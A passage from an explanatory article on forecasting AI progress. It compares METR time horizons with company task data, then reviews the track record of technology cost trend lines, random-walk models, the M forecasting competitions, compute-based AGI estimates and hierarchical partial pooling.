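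Part of the gap comes from the conversion. METR's own 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 in February was about 70 minutes. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have to double every month and a half, more than twice as fast as METR's November estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months. At METR's rate, the 80% horizon would have been a little over four hours, still about 20 times OpenAI's internal figure. Kwa's list of differences between METR's tasks and real work gives good reasons to expect a large gap.

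Naam also responds to the objections that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the data, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The last could greatly affect the 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks that staff give a model are impossible as described, the model has to pass 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.6's, this cuts the 80% horizon to a tenth of its length, but the 50% horizon by less than half. If 20% of the tasks are impossible, no model could reach 80% at any task length. METR removes broken tasks from its set, but a company's records of everyday work are likely to include some.

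Researchers also change which tasks they delegate as models improve. Suppose that in March they delegate 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and the model completes 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. By October it completes 80% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, but the researchers now trust it with harder work and delegate 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones. The overall rate falls to 40% even though the model improved on both kinds of task.

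Comparing only tasks of the same length is of limited help, because such tasks vary so much in difficulty. The bias can also overstate progress. If researchers learn what models do badly and stop asking for it, the success rate rises without any improvement in the models. A company could separate these effects by keeping a fixed sample of real tasks and running each new model on all of them.

Success rates on two-to-four-hour tasks, which cover a longer period, do not show the slow growth that Naam finds in OpenAI's internal horizon from June to October. They rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, an increase of about 1.0 in logits. With *β* between 0.6 and 0.8, roughly METR's range for recent models, the 50% horizon would have become four to six times as long over those months, doubling every three to four months. That is close to METR's own estimate, though a change in the tasks that staff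 delegated could have made the true rate faster or slower.

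## How well simple trend lines have forecast technology

A trend line fitted to mixed data can still forecast well, so much of the case for using one depends on its past accuracy. Simple trend lines have a good record of forecasting technology costs. Researchers used decades of past prices to reconstruct the forecasts a simple line would have given at the time, and found them useful up to 20 years ahead.

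### Hindcasts of 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six "laws" of how costs fall. They used yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. Each series covers 10 to 39 years.

| Law | What cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
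| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier |
| Goddard | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

"Moore's law" here means that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, so it is the same as the log-linear trend line. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the number of units ever made doubles.

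Nagy and colleagues tested the laws by hindcasting. They fitted each law only to data from before the forecast date, as Epoch AI does in its expanding-window test of AI curves, and measured the forecast errors in the logarithm of cost.

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Nordhaus's law, which uses two inputs, fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. The other law with two inputs forecast less accurately over long horizons, probably because its extra parameter fitted noise.

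The square root of the log error rose by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself grew faster the further ahead the forecast went. For household solar electricity, data up to 2009 gave a forecast of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of 2 either way. The forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of 5.

Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A forecaster therefore gains more from knowing how erratic a product's costs have been than from choosing among these laws.

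Moore's and Wright's laws forecast about equally well because production has usually grown exponentially too. If production doubles every three years and cost falls 10% a year, then cost falls 27% with each doubling, and both laws give the same forecast. Their forecasts would differ if production sped up, since only Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost. The data contain too few such cases to show which law is right. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate and that the two laws' forecasts were usually off in the same direction by similar amounts.

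Trend lines for AI have the same weakness. Training compute has grown exponentially throughout the period they cover, so even a line that closely fits progress over time can't show whether progress would continue if compute growth slowed.

### A random walk with drift

An ordinary regression line treats each year's deviation as temporary. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) instead model the log of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

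*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ.

Here *μ* is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Shocks are permanent, as in the economic series with a unit root. The forecast starts from the latest cost, not from a fitted line, and continues at the average rate of the last *m* yearly changes. For a forecast *τ* years ahead, the variance of the error is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

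The first term comes from the shocks that will accumulate before the forecast date, and the second from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. A regression band includes the error in the slope but not the accumulating shocks, so it widens much more slowly.

Farmer and Lafond use the price of solar modules as their example. It fell about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, to $0.82 per watt, with *K* = 0.15 and *m* = 33. The forecast for 2018 is $0.82 × e^(−0.5), or $0.50. Its standard error in logs is 0.15 × √(5 + 25/33) = 0.36, so the 95% band runs from $0.25 to $1.01, a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.36) ≈ 2.0 either way.

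For a regression on the same 34 years, the standard error five years ahead is

*s* × √(1 + 1/34 + 21.5²/3,272.5) = 1.08*s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the residuals, 21.5 is the number of years from the middle of the data to 2018, and 3,272.5 is the sum of the squared distances of the data years from that middle. A random walk with these settings typically leaves residuals with *s* of about 0.23. That gives a standard error of 0.25 and a factor of 1.6. Centred on the same forecast, the band runs from $0.30 to $0.81.

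The table gives the factor in either direction for each band. The last column also corrects for shocks that tend to carry over into the next year.

| Years ahead | Regression line | Random walk | Random walk, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

At one year the regression band is the wider of the two, because it doesn't account for how informative the latest price is, but it hardly grows after that. Correlated shocks would also scatter the past data more widely around the regression line, but the band's factor at five years would still be only about 1.9.

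Farmer and Lafond hindcast 53 technologies, basing each forecast on only the last five yearly changes. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as a plain random walk would produce, so Farmer and Lafond needed the correction to match them.

Solar prices since then also fit the widest band best. By late 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for roughly $0.10 a watt, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars. The forecast for 2024 was $0.27. The actual price is within the corrected band, which extends down to $0.06, but below the regression band, which ends at around $0.15. The comparison is rough because these were export prices during a glut.

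Two of Farmer and Lafond's results support fitting trend lines to long periods. Several of their series contain structural breaks, so the measured errors already include the errors that breaks cause. Their forecasts also improved as they lengthened the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, whereas forecasts of UK productivity were better with recent data.

The typical error five years ahead is 1.8 times as large when a trend is fitted to five yearly changes instead of 33, partly because *K* is itself uncertain. Fast-improving technologies are also more erratic. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, fell by 57% in a typical year, with *K* = 0.83. The central forecast five years ahead is a 67-fold fall, but the 95% band extends by a factor of more than 70 either way, so it includes no improvement at all.

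### What the record covers

Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals. Only transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing improved by much more than 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole series, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to leave out, so the record covers technologies that kept improving.

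The forecasting record also consists of costs per unit, mostly over a decade or more, and the units usually kept roughly the same meaning. In AI, the most similar measure is chip performance per dollar. Test scores are much less similar, because the best models often saturate a test within a year or two.

A trend line can forecast a technology's cost well but its output badly. Farmer and Lafond found that solar power could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if its growth trend continued. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of all energy.

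Trend lines can also underestimate how fast costs will fall. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test on six energy technologies in which both experts and statistical models tended to predict slower cost falls than occurred. Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts erred slightly in the other direction, predicting falls that were too fast, so there is no standard correction. In another case from the review, a more complex model, built on equations that ecologists use for interacting species, predicted the performance of passenger aircraft better than Moore's law did.

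### What the forecasting competitions found

Much of the wider evidence for simple methods comes from business and economic data. In 1981 the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis invited seven people to forecast 1,001 time series, in what became the first of the M competitions. The fifth, in 2020, drew 8,229 participants (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, *The future of forecasting competitions*, 2021).

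The early forecasting competitions found that simple methods were about as accurate as complex ones. The University of Nicosia's *M1 competition*, a summary by the organisers, also reports that combined forecasts were more accurate than the average of the methods they combined, and that the best method depended on how far ahead the forecasts were made and how error was measured. The third competition, which used 3,003 time series, had similar results.

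Simple did not mean a straight line, however. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed a damped trend, which assumes that growth fades. Its forecast *h* periods ahead is

level + (*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*^*h*) × slope,

where *φ* is between 0 and 1. Suppose an analyst applies this to the logarithm of a quantity that has been doubling every year, with *φ* = 0.9. The forecast after five years is 13-fold growth instead of 32-fold, and growth never exceeds 512-fold. In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on the 1,001 series of the first competition. It improved on linear trends, particularly at long horizons.

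Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted a flexible version of the damped trend method to the 3,003 series of the third Makridakis competition. Depending on how they set the starting values, the best fit was a damped trend in 70% or 84% of the series and a fixed straight line in only 7.9% or 0.1%.

This is a warning for anyone who extends an exponential for a decade, since these trends were linear in the original units and the yearly forecasts covered only six years. But forecasts of technology costs seem to need less damping than forecasts of sales or economic output. Farmer and Lafond used no damping and found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

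Combining forecasts works because their errors partly cancel. If two forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging them multiplies the error variance by (1 + *r*)/2. This halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated but cuts it by only 5% when *r* is 0.9. Averaging forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws therefore improves accuracy only slightly. The same probably applies to METR's time horizon and the ECI, which cover many of the same models.

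Later competitions weakened the case for simple methods. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) report in *The M4 Competition* that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in the fourth competition were combinations, mostly of statistical approaches. The winner was a hybrid of statistics and machine learning, with an error nearly 10% lower than the benchmark combination's. All six pure machine-learning entries were less accurate than that benchmark. In the fifth competition, machine learning beat the statistical methods.

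The change came partly from the data. The two best methods in the fourth competition learned from many series at once, and the fifth competition used related sales figures from ten US stores. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues caution that the fifth competition's results may not hold even for other retailers. AI forecasters have only a few series, each with a few dozen points, which is much closer to the conditions in which simple methods did well.

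### Starting from causes instead

A good record of forecasting costs is weak evidence that trend lines can forecast abilities that AI does not yet have. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI already does with some competence. For tasks it cannot do, Erdil would start from how hard they are and what resources they need.

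Erdil's main evidence is a series of failed forecasts. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in the previous 20 years towards human-level ability, and extrapolated from their answers that getting there would take a century or more. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only tasks whose rules a programmer could write out. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

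Only Hanson's forecast resembles a trend line. The other forecasters made a different mistake by assuming that AI would remain the same kind of technology. But Erdil's warning applies to any series that starts near zero, as the scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 did.

Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over the first 30 years of life. Developers already train models with more than that, so they lack a good enough learning algorithm. Erdil estimates that evolution used at most 10^45 operations to find one, and assumes that the compute needed to find another is equally likely to be at any order of magnitude between what the field has already used and that limit. If the field has used 10^30 operations and the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers 3 of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of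 success. Starting from 10^26, the chance is 16%. Erdil halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true figure is well above 10% because extra compute can make up for a worse algorithm.

This calculation also depends on a trend line, because the thousandfold growth is an extrapolation. No data support the assumption of an even spread over orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the method on dozens of past cases. It is more useful for casting doubt on long forecasts based on current abilities than for predicting dates.

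Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, have no such record either. In April 2026 the research organisation RAND published a survey of AGI forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models drafted much of it, and the researchers checked those drafts. According to the survey, trend extrapolation has the advantage of using observable data, and forecasters can check several independent trends against one another. But extrapolation cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus, and the link between test scores and general intelligence is unclear. Developers may also train for the tests that forecasters track.

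In their survey, Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of compute trends as high, continued scaling laws as medium, and specific dates for AGI as low. They base these ratings on how consistent and independent the signals are, not on their past accuracy. They also note that forecasts can influence outcomes. Chipmakers used Moore's law to plan their investments, which helped to keep it true. Trend lines in computing may therefore have a good record partly because companies were trying to stay on them.

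### Partial pooling

Forecasters do not have to choose between one line for all groups and a separate line for each. A hierarchical model treats each group's slope as a draw from a common distribution, and estimates the average and spread of that distribution from all the groups together. This is called partial pooling. In a simple version, the estimate for one group is

*w* × (its own slope) + (1 − *w*) × (the average slope), with *w* = *D*² / (*D*² + *e*²),

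where *D* is the standard deviation of the true slopes across groups and *e* is the standard error of the group's own slope. A group with precise data keeps roughly its own slope, while a group with poor data moves towards the average.

Shrinking a slope toward the median can change the estimate substantially. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell 880-fold a year, but the line was fitted to only four points, and its slope had a standard error of about 1.7 in natural logs. The median decline across Epoch AI's benchmarks was 50-fold a year. If true slopes vary with a standard deviation of 1 on the same scale, the fitted slope gets a weight *w* of 0.26, and the estimate shrinks to about 105-fold. The estimate for GPT-4's score on the same benchmark changes only from 43-fold to 47-fold, because it was already close to the median.

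Nagy and colleagues used partial pooling to model how forecast errors grow. Giving each of the 62 technologies its own starting error and growth rate would have required 124 parameters, but treating these values as draws from one distribution required only three. Farmer and Lafond estimated drift and volatility separately for each technology, but used one value for the correlation between shocks because the individual series were too short to estimate it.

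For this to work, analysts would need enough comparable groups of AI data to estimate *D*, and a handful of benchmarks or product classes is not enough. If *D* is 2 instead of 1 in the GPQA example, the estimate rises from 105-fold to about 260-fold. Analysts would also need to define the groups before looking at the slopes, keep the units constant and include every model, even those that set no record.

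Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A rise in the price of aluminium has little effect on the cost of DNA sequencing, but AI series are linked because the same few developers produce nearly all the points in every one. The price war of May 2024 and the arrival of reasoning models affected many of these series at once. Averaging across groups does not remove a shock they all share, so the model would need a separate term for such shocks. However, a few years of data contain too few of them to estimate how large the next one might be.
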